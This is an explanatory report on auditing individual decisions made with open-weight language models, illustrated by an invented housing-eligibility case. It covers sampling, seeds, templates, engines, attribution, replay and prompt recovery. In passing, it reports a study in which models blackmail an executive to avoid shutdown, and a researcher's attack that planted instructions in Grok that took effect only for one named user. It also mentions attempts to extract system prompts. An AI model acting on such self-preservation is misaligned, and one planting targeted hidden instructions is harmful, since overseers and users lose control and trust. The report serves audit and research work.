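# What open model weights let outsiders audit about individual AI decisions

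## What a single AI decision is computed from

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for outsiders to download and run. An organisation can use such a model in decisions about people, for example to label a benefit claim or score a job application. A decision here means one output about one case, together with any reason given. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to make or prepare the decision. An auditor is an outsider who wants to check the decision but does not control the system that made it.

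An auditor can download the same model and run it again, but that alone isn't enough to check whether the decision holds up. The same weights can give different outputs when the text, the random draws or the serving software differ, so an audit has to start by identifying everything that went into the output.

### Open weights, fully open releases and API-only access

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries published a shared vocabulary, the *G7 Vision on AI Openness* (2026), with four tiers. "Weights Available AI" comes with its weights and the code needed to run it, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" comes with the same two things under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible, the training data; the top tier requires the data in full. For an auditor the download matters more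 than the licence, so "open weights" here covers every model whose parameters outsiders can download and run, whether or not the training data and code are public. Fully open releases are the small part of this group that publish the rest as well. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe one from Switzerland, with weights, training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Such releases are rare among the best-known models. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* sorted 40 downloadable models into the G7 tiers and found none in the upper two, though it had left out the fully open OLMo and Pythia as uncompetitive. At the far end are models such as Claude and GPT, which, as Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes, are available only through an API: the user sends text to a provider's servers and gets text back.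 (A provider is whoever runs the model and returns its outputs, and it may be the operator itself.)

When a model labels a case, it computes the label without the training data, whose influence is already in the weights. Keeping that data private does limit what an auditor can learn about the model's history. The Open Source Initiative argues that without training code or checkpoints, outsiders cannot find out when and where a bias entered the model. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, adds that a regulator cannot look for bias in data they cannot see. Similarly, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, consider open weights sufficient for testing what a model does, but only sometimes sufficient for explaining its internal mechanisms.

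A downloaded model file doesn't change, but a model available only through an API can change or be withdrawn before an auditor tests it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of prime number recognition run on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scores differed by as much as 60% between versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

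Running that file can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eleven high-end graphics processors (GPUs) at its original 16-bit precision, which cost more than $300,000 at early-2025 prices. Eight are enough at 8-bit precision, but an auditor who runs the model that way is computing with different numbers from an operator who runs it at 16-bit.

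### From an application to a label

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A housing office uses an open-weight model to label applications "Eligible" or "Not eligible". For one application, a search component retrieves six passages, and the model labels the application based on them. The office records "Not eligible".

The office's software first assembles the context, which is all the text and data the model receives for this decision. The context includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the application and the six passages, and it can include tool results or earlier messages. The applicant may have seen only the application, and recovering the rest is a large separate task.

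A language model receives all this material as one sequence of tokens, which it then continues. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. A chat template joins the parts into that sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where the instructions end and the user's message begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many open models, shows two models tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, that use different control tokens, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the template leaves out the control tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

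The template can also switch behaviour on and off. In Apertus 1.5, a flag in the template controls "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Xu and colleagues report that this mode raises the smaller model's mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points, with the weights unchanged. The software that runs the model can also change the prompt. vLLM, a widely used engine (the software that loads a model and generates text with it), has a setting that keeps only the last *k* tokens of a prompt. If the housing office's context exceeded that limit, vLLM would remove tokens from the start, where the system prompt usually is, and a stored copy of the full text would not show the cut. An auditor therefore needs the final list of tokens as well as the documents it was built from.

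The model takes those tokens and outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score for how well a token would come next. The first Apertus models had vocabularies of 131,072 tokens. In the housing case, "Not eligible" has a logit of 12.125 and "Eligible" has 12.0625. We treat each label as a single token and assume that no other token's logit comes close, so only these two matter.

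A sampler then picks a token. It divides each logit z by a setting called the temperature, τ, and converts the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The office runs the model at temperature 1, so the gap of 0.0625 gives "Not eligible" a probability of 51.6% and "Eligible" 48.4%. A lower temperature widens the difference (at 0.5 the split is 53.1 to 46.9), and temperature zero means "greedy" sampling, which always takes the highest logit. At temperature 1 the sampler draws at random, and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws, determines the result. The same application can therefore get a different decision with a different seed.

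By default, vLLM samples at temperature 1 with no seed, so an operator who keeps the defaults may leave no seed to find. A recorded seed helps only if its stream of random numbers is used for that request alone. For this reason, *CoRun* (2026), a design for repeatable model serving, ties the random state to each request, so that identical logits lead to identical tokens.

Other settings act between the logits and the draw. "Top-p" restricts the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a threshold. At a top-p of 0.5, "Not eligible" reaches the threshold alone, so an application with nearly even odds is always refused. An operator can also forbid every token outside an approved list, or add a fixed bias to chosen tokens. A bias of 0.1 on "Eligible" would put it ahead of "Not eligible". A recorded setting may also differ from the one used, since vLLM raises any temperature between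 zero and 0.01 to 0.01. None of these settings or adjustments is visible in the weights.

The chosen token is added to the sequence and the model computes the next set of logits, repeating until the output ends. A parser, usually a few lines of code, then extracts the label from the text. A parser that only searches for the word "eligible" will find it inside "Not eligible" and can return the wrong label. vLLM's sampling settings stop an output after 16 tokens unless the operator raises the limit, which would cut off a model that gives its reasons before its label. Once the label is extracted, a rule or a person acts on it, for example by closing the file or sending the applicant a letter.

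### One formula for the output

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, a November 2026 paper on making model servers repeatable, put the model's part of this into one line:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here y is the output, and the other letters stand for what it depends on.

- x is the prompt. For an audit this has to mean the exact tokens, after the template has done its work.
- s is the sampling seed.
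- M is the model: its code and its weights.
- D is the deployment, which takes in the engine and its build, the type of GPU, and the way the model is spread over several GPUs.
- T is a set of fixed kernel settings, which the paper calls a "commitment tuple". A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Computers round as they add, so two kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can return slightly different sums. T fixes the values that decide which kernel runs and how it groups its additions.
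- B is the state of the batch: the other requests that the server is processing at the same moment, this request's position among them, and how much of its prompt the server already holds in its cache.

The semicolons separate these terms into those that come with the request, those the operator can hold fixed, and those that depend on conditions at the time. B has nothing to do with the applicant, but it can change the output on an engine with standard settings. T is fixed only if someone deliberately fixes it, because standard engines change their choice of kernels as traffic changes.

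The formula omits temperature, top-p and the other sampler settings, so an auditor has to add them. These settings, M, D, T and the template make up the configuration, which is everything the operator can fix in advance that can change an output, apart from the inputs and the seed. The configuration excludes B because B depends on the server's traffic at that moment. F covers only the steps from the finished prompt to the output tokens. It excludes the search that selected the six passages, the parser, and whoever acted on the label.

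### How much of M the download supplies

Published weights are only part of M, which also includes code. Even the weights are useful only to someone who knows which ones the operator ran, and a model's name may not identify them. Xu and colleagues list five repositories for "Apertus 1.5 8B", one for the final version and four for earlier stages of training, with further checkpoints stored as branches.

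A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file or a text, and it changes if any bit of the original changes. If the housing office recorded the hash of its weights, an auditor can download the published file, compute its hash and compare the two. A match shows that the office's file and the published file are the same, but not that the office's server had that file loaded when it labelled the application.

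Often there will be no match, because operators and providers modify the weights they download. They may train the model further on their own cases or quantise it (store the weights at lower precision to save memory). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines open-weight models that several companies host under the same name, and lists quantisation, context length and safety wrappers among the things that vary between hosts. Its main finding is that the model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using.

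A decision also depends on the code that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models through five engines and compared each engine with a reference implementation. They held the weights, prompts, precision and hardware constant, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems under the reference implementation and 61.9% under the Ollama engine. Its answers differed between the two on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions (27%).

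That is the worst case in the study. On the same problems, another model's scores stayed within a tenth of a point across every engine. Long answers are also more sensitive to the choice of engine than one-word labels, because one changed token early on can change everything after it. Still, Pape and colleagues found that engines often disagreed on more answers than the difference in scores would suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. An applicant whose answer changes is affected even if the average stays the same. The two logits in the housing case are 0.0625 apart, so a change of engine could change the decision.

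The weights file does not contain the engine's own implementation of the model, which can be counted as part of either M or D.

### Four questions an audit can ask

People who want a decision to be "auditable" can mean at least four things by it:

- Can an outsider regenerate the output?
- Did this model and this input produce it?
- Which inputs mattered?
- Was the decision right, and was it lawful?

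To regenerate the output, an auditor does a replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the recorded configuration again and comparing the results. For the housing application, a replay without the original seed would produce "Eligible" almost half the time even if the office had done everything it said it did, so a mismatch would not be evidence against the office.

A match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can choose the seed to get a particular result. An official who had already decided to refuse the application and wanted a record to justify it could try different seeds until the model printed "Not eligible", which at these odds would take about two attempts, and then file that seed. Every replay would then match. Showing that this model and this input produced the label on the day requires evidence from that day, such as a seed that the office had fixed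 before it saw the result.

To find out which inputs mattered, an auditor has to rerun the model with changed inputs. They can delete one of the six passages, compute the logits again and see whether the order of the two labels reverses. The weights are most useful here, because even a complete log of the original run doesn't contain the result. The auditor doesn't need the seed, since the test compares the scores before any sampling.

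Whether the refusal was right depends on the housing rules and the applicant's circumstances, which the formula includes only as text that somebody put into x. If one of the six passages quotes an income limit that the office has since replaced, a perfect replay will return "Not eligible" again, even though the refusal was wrong.

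## What an auditor can test with the weights in hand

Suppose the auditor of the housing decision has downloaded the model's weights, has the exact tokens it received (the next section covers how to recover them), and knows that the office sampled at temperature 1. The auditor can then score the recorded output, run the case again, change a fact in it, and examine the model's internal computations.

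### Scoring the recorded output

The auditor doesn't have to generate anything to find out how likely the recorded output was. They feed the prompt and the output through the model together, and at each position they read the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The product of these is the probability of the whole output:

p(y_1 … y_T | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the output's t-th token. Computing the probability takes one pass through the model and no seed. In the housing case the output is a single token, so its probability is 51.6%, which follows from the logit gap of 0.0625. The probability of "Eligible" is 48.4%.

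Language models rarely choose between nearly tied tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured the gap between the best and second-best token across several models and benchmarks. The median gap was between 4 and 19, and a gap of 4 makes the best token about 55 times as likely as the second-best. Only about 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie.

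The applicant learns that the same system, given the same application, would have printed "Eligible" on nearly half of its runs. The label is therefore weak evidence that the application fails the rules, and the applicant has good reason to ask for a human review. But 48.4% is not the chance that they are eligible, because nobody has checked the model's scores against correct housing decisions. The applicant's income may be plainly over the limit, in which case the refusal was right and the model was just bad at recognizing such cases. Even a score of 99.9% for refusal wouldn't show that the refusal was right, since the model could be applying an outdated limit.

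The figure is also not reliable to three digits. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a model at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5, which is eight times the housing gap. If the gap moved by that much, the probability of refusal could be anywhere from 39% to 64%. An auditor who can't match the precision the office used can still report that the decision was close, but not which label scored higher.

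If the model writes a reason before its label, scoring the label alone is misleading. Once the text contains "the household income exceeds the limit", the model may give "Not eligible" a probability of 99%, and the decision will look certain. The uncertainty came earlier, when the model might have written a different sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) reports this effect in a model screening résumés. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model answered no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own, because the text before it had already settled the answer.

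### Running the case again

When a model gives a written reason with its decision, the probability of refusal is a sum over every reason it might have written, and there are too many to list. The auditor has to estimate the probability by resampling, which means running the same prompt many times with different seeds and counting how often the model refuses.

If a model refuses with probability p, the share of refusals observed over n runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a decision near 50%, 100 runs estimate the share to within about 10 points either way (a 95% interval), which is enough to show that the decision was close. Distinguishing 51.6% from 50% would take roughly 4,000 runs.

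*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of models that grade other models for leaderboards, proposes at least five reruns for any published entry. It also gives the chance that two runs disagree as 2p(1−p), where p is the probability of one of the two labels. This chance reaches its maximum of one half when the labels are equally likely, and the housing case is very close to that maximum. Five reruns seem too few when the result matters to one person. If the opposite label comes up one time in twenty, five runs will miss it 77% of the time.

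Decisions this close occur with realistic documents. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts they selected for their unstable answers, 46.3% of the answers were yes on average. Because of that selection, the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Changing one fact

Resampling shows how often the decision goes the other way, but not which parts of the input influenced it. To find out, the auditor edits the input. Suppose the application mentions old rent arrears, and deleting that line moves the gap from 0.0625 to −0.3. The probability of refusal then falls from 51.6% to 42.6%, so the line had added nine percentage points.

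For a single-token label the auditor reads this change directly from the logits. For longer outputs they have to rerun both versions, and it helps a great deal to use the same seeds for both. Call the probability of refusal p before the edit and q after it. With unrelated seeds, the two versions give different labels with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p), which is about 50% here and would be about 50% even if the edit had no effect. With a shared seed, both versions face the same random draw, and the label changes only if that draw falls between q and p. This happens for |p − q| of the seeds: 9% here, and none at all if the edit has no effect. (The result is exact for a single two-way choice. In a long output the benefit fades once one token differs, because the remaining draws then apply to different text.)

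If the office recorded its seed, the auditor can also test whether the arrears line changed the actual decision. If the recorded draw lies inside that 9% band, the applicant would have got "Eligible" without the line. If it lies outside, the line raised the risk of refusal but did not change the outcome. This test only works on an engine that gives the same output for the same input and seed. Xin and colleagues report that seeded runs of Llama-3.1-70B on their system replay bit for bit even when the other requests on the server change.

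An edit can also change the result simply because almost any rewording would. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated pipeline for such experiments. One model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, proposes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and counts how often the behaviour appears in fresh samples. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B misstated what the small function randomNum(max, min) returns. When the pipeline renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were the cause. Other behaviours, such as the name of a character in a story, changed after almost any rewording, and the researchers filtered those out of their evaluation.

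The housing decision could easily be one of the unstable ones, because at a gap of 0.0625 a different date format might reverse the two labels. The auditor should also make several edits that ought not to matter, like changing the reference number, and see how far those move the gap. If they move it as far as editing the arrears line does, the auditor has little reason to attribute the decision to the arrears.

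Deleting the retrieved passage that quotes the income limit may change nothing, because the model may also know the limit from its training. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) took 120 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer from memory. When they added a passage that agreed with the remembered answer, the model gave that answer 119 times, which didn't show whether it had used the passage. When they added a passage that contradicted the remembered answer, the model followed the passage 75 times and gave the remembered answer 37 times. So the auditor should test the model with a different income limit in the passage, as well as with the passage deleted. If the different figure changes the label, the model follows the passage when it conflicts with memory, but this doesn't show that the model relied on the passage in the original run.

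### Looking inside the model

An auditor could also run all of these tests except the scoring through an API, as long as the provider still offers the model, but would need the weights to examine the model's internals.

In activation patching, the auditor runs the original application and an edited version, and saves the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. They then run the original again while copying in one activation from the edited run, and measure how far the logit gap F moves:

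ΔF = F(original run with the copied activation) − F(original run)

If copying the activations at the income figure in one layer removes most of the difference between the two runs, the information about income passes through that point. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates this approach as rigorous about causes but says it requires a lot of computation.

Researchers use an attribution graph to try to map many of these paths at once. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, they replace parts of the original model with an approximate "replacement model" that breaks its activations into simpler features. They then draw weighted arrows from the input tokens through the features to the output. Each weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the target. Because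 the graph describes the replacement model, it is only as good as the approximation. Tan and colleagues add that this approach usually handles only short prompts, and that researchers have to train the replacement parts separately for each model. An office that has fine-tuned its own model probably won't have replacement parts trained for it.

Tan and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, in an experiment close to what an auditor would want to do. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, found the token where each answer first went wrong, and calculated how much each input token contributed to the logit gap between that token and a better one. Where these contributions explained nothing, they built a graph of the internal states. They could find a suitable pair of tokens in only 17% of failures on long agent tasks, about 20% on two other benchmarks,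 and 41% in mathematics. For those failures, the input contributions alone were usually enough to identify the problem on three benchmarks, but many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained even with the graph. The researchers also excluded every case with a logit gap of 1 or less, partly because limited precision alone can shift logits by 0.5, and this rule would exclude the housing example, whose gap is 1/16.

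Input attribution gives each token a score for its contribution to the output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed these scores for 120 questions on an open model. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total and the question 25%. The question's share understates its influence, because the question also shaped that earlier output. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such scores that the question hardly mattered. If the housing model writes a reason and then a label, a naive attribution will attribute the label to the reason. To find out which passage in the prompt mattered, the auditor has to hold the written reason fixed and score only the prompt's tokens.

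Attribution is also bad at detecting what is missing. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution to a model's internal features could find a sentiment signal they had inserted into or deleted from a sentence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. They used GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models. But the weakness would matter in a housing office, where an applicant may be refused because they didn't send a document.

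Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations and describe them in words or as a list of features. They gave a second AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made from the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tool had helped uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The experiment left out activation patching because anyone who can intervene on the model can make the edit and see the result.

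An auditor with the weights is in that position, so they should edit and rerun first, and look inside the model only if they need to know the mechanism. Another reason for caution about internal signals is that a signal that predicts a label may have little to do with causing it. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, the size of the change in the model's internal state predicted very well whether the model would follow the passage or its memory (0.960 on the same scale). A particular direction of change predicted this much less well (0.593), but pushing the state in that direction was the better way to control the choice.

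### Testing the model's written reason

The housing office may have stored a reason with its label, and the applicant may have received that reason as the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats such text as faithful only if it names every causally important factor and correctly describes how these factors together led to the conclusion.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a user's suggested answer, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the "thinking" text that models write before they answer, but in only 28.6% of the answers themselves.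 An office that stores the answer and discards the thinking would lose most of this evidence. The rates also depend on the grading method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A stated reason can also have little effect on a model's decision. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Some of the models wrote that their survival came first. The researchers regenerated the text until that idea no longer appeared anywhere, and the models' choices hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

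In another experiment, researchers took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An auditor who searches the reasoning for one false sentence may not find any, because the hint has biased many small choices.

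*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses activation patching to test whether a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. The method replaces the activations at one step with those from a step that implies a different answer, then checks whether the model gives the answer implied by the new step. By this stricter measure, the usual test, which edits the written reasoning, overstates how faithful that reasoning is.

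The housing auditor can start with a simpler test. If the stored reason for a refusal is that income exceeds the limit, the auditor can lower the income in the application to below the limit and run it again. If the model still refuses about as often, the income did not cause the refusal.

### A biased model and one refusal

Much of the published evidence is about how a model behaves on average. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference far too large to be chance. When the decision differed between the two versions, the model cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in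 one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

This is good evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that religion decided any particular refusal. Suppose the model refuses 40 of every 100 applicants who don't belong to a minority religion. At least 3.7 of those 40 would have been approved with the other sentence in their application, but the average doesn't identify which ones. The 3.7 points are also a net figure, so the sentence may have hurt some applicants while helping a larger number. Because such effects can cancel out, a fact can decide one person's case even if the model shows no bias on average.

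Even when the decision flipped between the two versions of an application, that doesn't prove the added sentence changed the outcome for that applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one response per version, so some of the flips may be ordinary variation between runs. That variation averages out over 2,500 applications, but not within a single one. A refused applicant who suspects religious bias needs the test run on their own application, many times with the sentence and many times without it.

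### How much the weights are worth to an auditor

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for letting auditors see inside a model. An auditor who can only send queries learns only how the system responds to the inputs they thought to try. They can't separate the model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. "White-box" access to weights and activations lets auditors run patching and other internal tests, search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

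Casper and colleagues were writing about access that a company would have to grant. With open weights, nobody has to grant it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't take back a published model from someone who has the hardware to run it. An auditor with the context could therefore run every test in this section, now or in ten years, and publish the method for others to repeat, even though the housing office and the model's developer might both prefer that nobody looked. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives examples of such outside work, including a study of demographic bias in clinical uses of its Olmo models. Ai2 has an interest in the argument because it develops open models. It also says that researchers need the training data and code as well as the weights.

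In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) examined released models that predict how to run a power grid. When they renumbered the parts of a grid without changing the grid itself, the predictions changed. In one model, they swapped intermediate values between the two runs until the discrepancy score fell from 30.5 to 0.00005. This traced the fault to the code that prepares data for the neural network. They couldn't have done this with queries alone, but the fault was outside the weights, and they found it because the developers had released that code too.

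The housing office has released nothing of the kind, so critics can reply that the weights alone don't determine its decision. Casper and colleagues themselves ask for both access to the model and "outside-the-box" access, which includes code and deployment details. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, shows how much the output can depend on deployment even when the weights and the prompt are known. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to one open-weight model on one server, several at a time. With a setting turned on that makes each output independent of the other requests, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run. When only that setting was turned off, the full text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on 5.

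The critics are right about those five prompts, and the housing decision would probably be among them. The label stayed the same on the other 65, so for most decisions an auditor with the weights and the exact prompt could determine what the model would answer without knowing what else the server was doing. The auditor can also tell from the logits or from resampling whether a case is close. The critics' objection is much stronger when the prompt is uncertain. If the auditor has one wrong passage or the wrong template, every test will give precise results about a decision the office never made.

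Each test also depends on one further item that the download doesn't include:

| Test | What the auditor can learn | Missing item that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Score the recorded output | How likely this output was, and how close the alternative came | The exact list of tokens the model received |
| Resample | How often the decision goes the other way | The sampler settings, such as temperature and top-p |
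| Change one fact, same seed | Whether that fact changed the label in the actual run | The recorded seed, or an engine that repeats its own runs exactly |
| Replace a retrieved passage | Whether the model follows that passage when it changes | The passages as they stood on the day |
| Patch activations or build an attribution graph | Where in the model a fact takes effect | The operator's own version of the weights, if it fine-tuned or quantised them |
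| Check the written reason against reruns | Whether the stated reason affected the label | The full reasoning text, including any "thinking" the operator discarded |

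## Reconstructing everything the model was given

The auditor needs the whole context to run any of these tests, but the housing applicant can supply only the application. Besides the system prompt and the six passages, the office's software may have added the date, earlier correspondence, or a field showing that the office had refused the applicant before. The auditor has to recover all of this or show that the missing parts don't matter.

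### What an outsider usually lacks

Most of the missing parts are text that the software added to the prompt. But safety filters, routing and adapters can change the result even when the auditor has the whole prompt. A safety filter is a separate program that blocks or rewrites text entering or leaving the model. Routing software decides which of several models handles a request. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that an engine loads on top of the published ones.

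| Missing part | How its absence shows | Can an outsider recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reruns use another format or apply other criteria | Only if the operator discloses it |
| Chat template | Reruns ramble or continue the user's message | Usually, from the model's download page, if the auditor knows the version and the operator didn't change it |
| Conversation history | The output refers to something that isn't in the known text | Partly: the user may have a copy, but the software may have shortened it |
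| Memory (notes saved from earlier sessions) | The output relies on facts from another conversation | Only from the operator's or provider's stored notes and logs |
| Retrieved passages | The stated reason cites a rule that isn't in the known text | Partly, by searching again, if the document collection hasn't changed |
| Order of the passages | The label changes when the auditor shuffles them | Not directly, but the auditor can try every order |
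| Tool results | The output contains a figure with no visible origin | Rarely, because a live database will have changed |
| Date | Ages and deadlines come out wrong | Usually, from the date of the decision |
| User attributes | People who send the same text get different answers | Partly: applicants know their own details, but not which ones the software inserted |
| Safety filter | Stock phrases appear that the model itself hardly ever produces | Not from the weights |
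| Routing | Identical requests get answers of different style or quality | Only from the operator's logs |
| Adapter | The recorded output is very improbable under the public weights | Only if the operator hands over the file |

Most of these signs only appear in long outputs. The housing office recorded only "Not eligible", which looks the same whatever is missing. Suppose the auditor has two candidate prompts, A and B, and the model refuses with probability 51.6% under A and 60% under B. The recorded refusal favours B by a factor of 1.16, which is almost no evidence. A written reason is far more informative. If the reason has 100 tokens and each is on average 10% more likely under A, it favours A by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000 to one. But these ratios only compare the prompts the auditor thought of, and the real prompt may be neither.

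System prompts are hard to recover because few companies publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reviewed nine AI companies on evidence up to June 2026 and found that only Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and apps but not its API, and they omit the descriptions of the model's tools. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that DeepSeek and Meta did not disclose the prompts of their own hosted services, even though they had published their weights. A developer's prompt would also be of little use in the housing case, because an operator that runs an open-weight model writes its own prompt.

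Outsiders sometimes try to get a model to reveal its prompt, and *System Prompts Leaks* collects texts obtained this way from major chatbots. An auditor can't check such a text against the original without the company's help. The blogger Willison (2026) describes how a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and got a refusal. The refusal first looked like a deliberate block, and then perhaps like a display fault. Willison also noted that the chatbot might have been searching the web and finding the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. So even an answer that looks complete may be the prompt of a different product.

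The same weblog has an example of hidden user attributes. In 2024 Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger used this to write instructions that took effect only for a user with a particular name. Two people could therefore send Grok the same text and get different answers without seeing why.

To check retrieved passages, the auditor can repeat the search and compare the results. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the consistency of the search from the consistency of the model given fixed passages. It measures search consistency by Jaccard overlap, the number of passages two searches share divided by the number of different passages they return in total. If a new search for the housing application returns five of the original six passages and one new one,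 the overlap is 5/7, or 71%, but the missing passage could be the one with the income limit. Search results and the text extracted from documents can also vary between runs, so a repeated search can't replace a stored copy of the passages.

### The Kimi K2 template failure

An auditor who has every message can still feed the model the wrong tokens. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. The engineer used 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to compare providers. Many of them should lead to a tool call, which is structured text the model produces to make the surrounding software do something, such as run a search. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones, while vLLM, running the public weights, produced 218 valid ones.

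Most of the difference came from a few missing tokens at the end of the prompt. These control tokens open the assistant's turn, and Kimi's template adds them only when the software sets an option named add_generation_prompt. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a function lists by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all for extra arguments, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Without the tokens, the model continued the conversation in plain text. The engineer found the fault by applying the template outside vLLM and sending in the finished text, which resolved most of the failures.

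Another bug affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When a message consisted only of a tool call, its text was an empty string, which vLLM converted into its standard internal format, a list with one empty text item. Kimi's template was written to handle a string, so it printed the whole list into the model's prompt, adding brackets and other programming syntax that were not in the original conversation.

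Each tool call also has an ID. Kimi K2's IDs should have the form functions.search:2, but a history from another system may contain shorter ones like search:0, and the model sometimes copies that form. vLLM's parser discarded a valid tool call because its ID had no full stop. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming every ID in the history before the model receives it. An outsider who copied the weights, the template and the user's messages would still be missing that step.

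After Moonshot corrected the template, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid tool calls (the post gives both 1,007 and 971). It also produced more than 300 invalid ones. Some of these called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot prevents this with a constrained decoder, the "Enforcer", which only allows tokens that fit the tools on offer. A decoder of this kind sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

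p′_i = p_i / Σ_(j allowed) p_j

An auditor who scores a recorded output using only the weights would compute each token's raw probability, p_i, but the service sampled from p′_i, the probabilities rescaled over the allowed tokens. If the allowed tokens had a total raw probability of 30%, a token with a raw probability of 27% would have had a 90% chance of appearing.

The messages were correct, and the errors arose after the user sent them. If a provider had logged only the messages, the log would look the same for a broken run and a working one. Storing the finished text is better, but it can still be ambiguous, because the same characters can stand for a control token or for several ordinary tokens that spell its name. The list of token IDs doesn't have this problem. The engineer calls it the "ultimate ground truth" and mentions that vLLM's API can return it, although these three bugs could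 be solved without it.

Moonshot fixed the template without changing the weights. One person who downloaded "Kimi K2" before the fix and another who downloaded it after could have identical weights but build different prompts, so the housing auditor needs the template as it was on the day of the decision. Kimi's failure was easy to notice because more than a thousand tool calls were missing. A similar bug in the housing office's software might shift the gap between the two labels by 0.1 while the output still looked like an ordinary "Not eligible".

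### How much small differences matter

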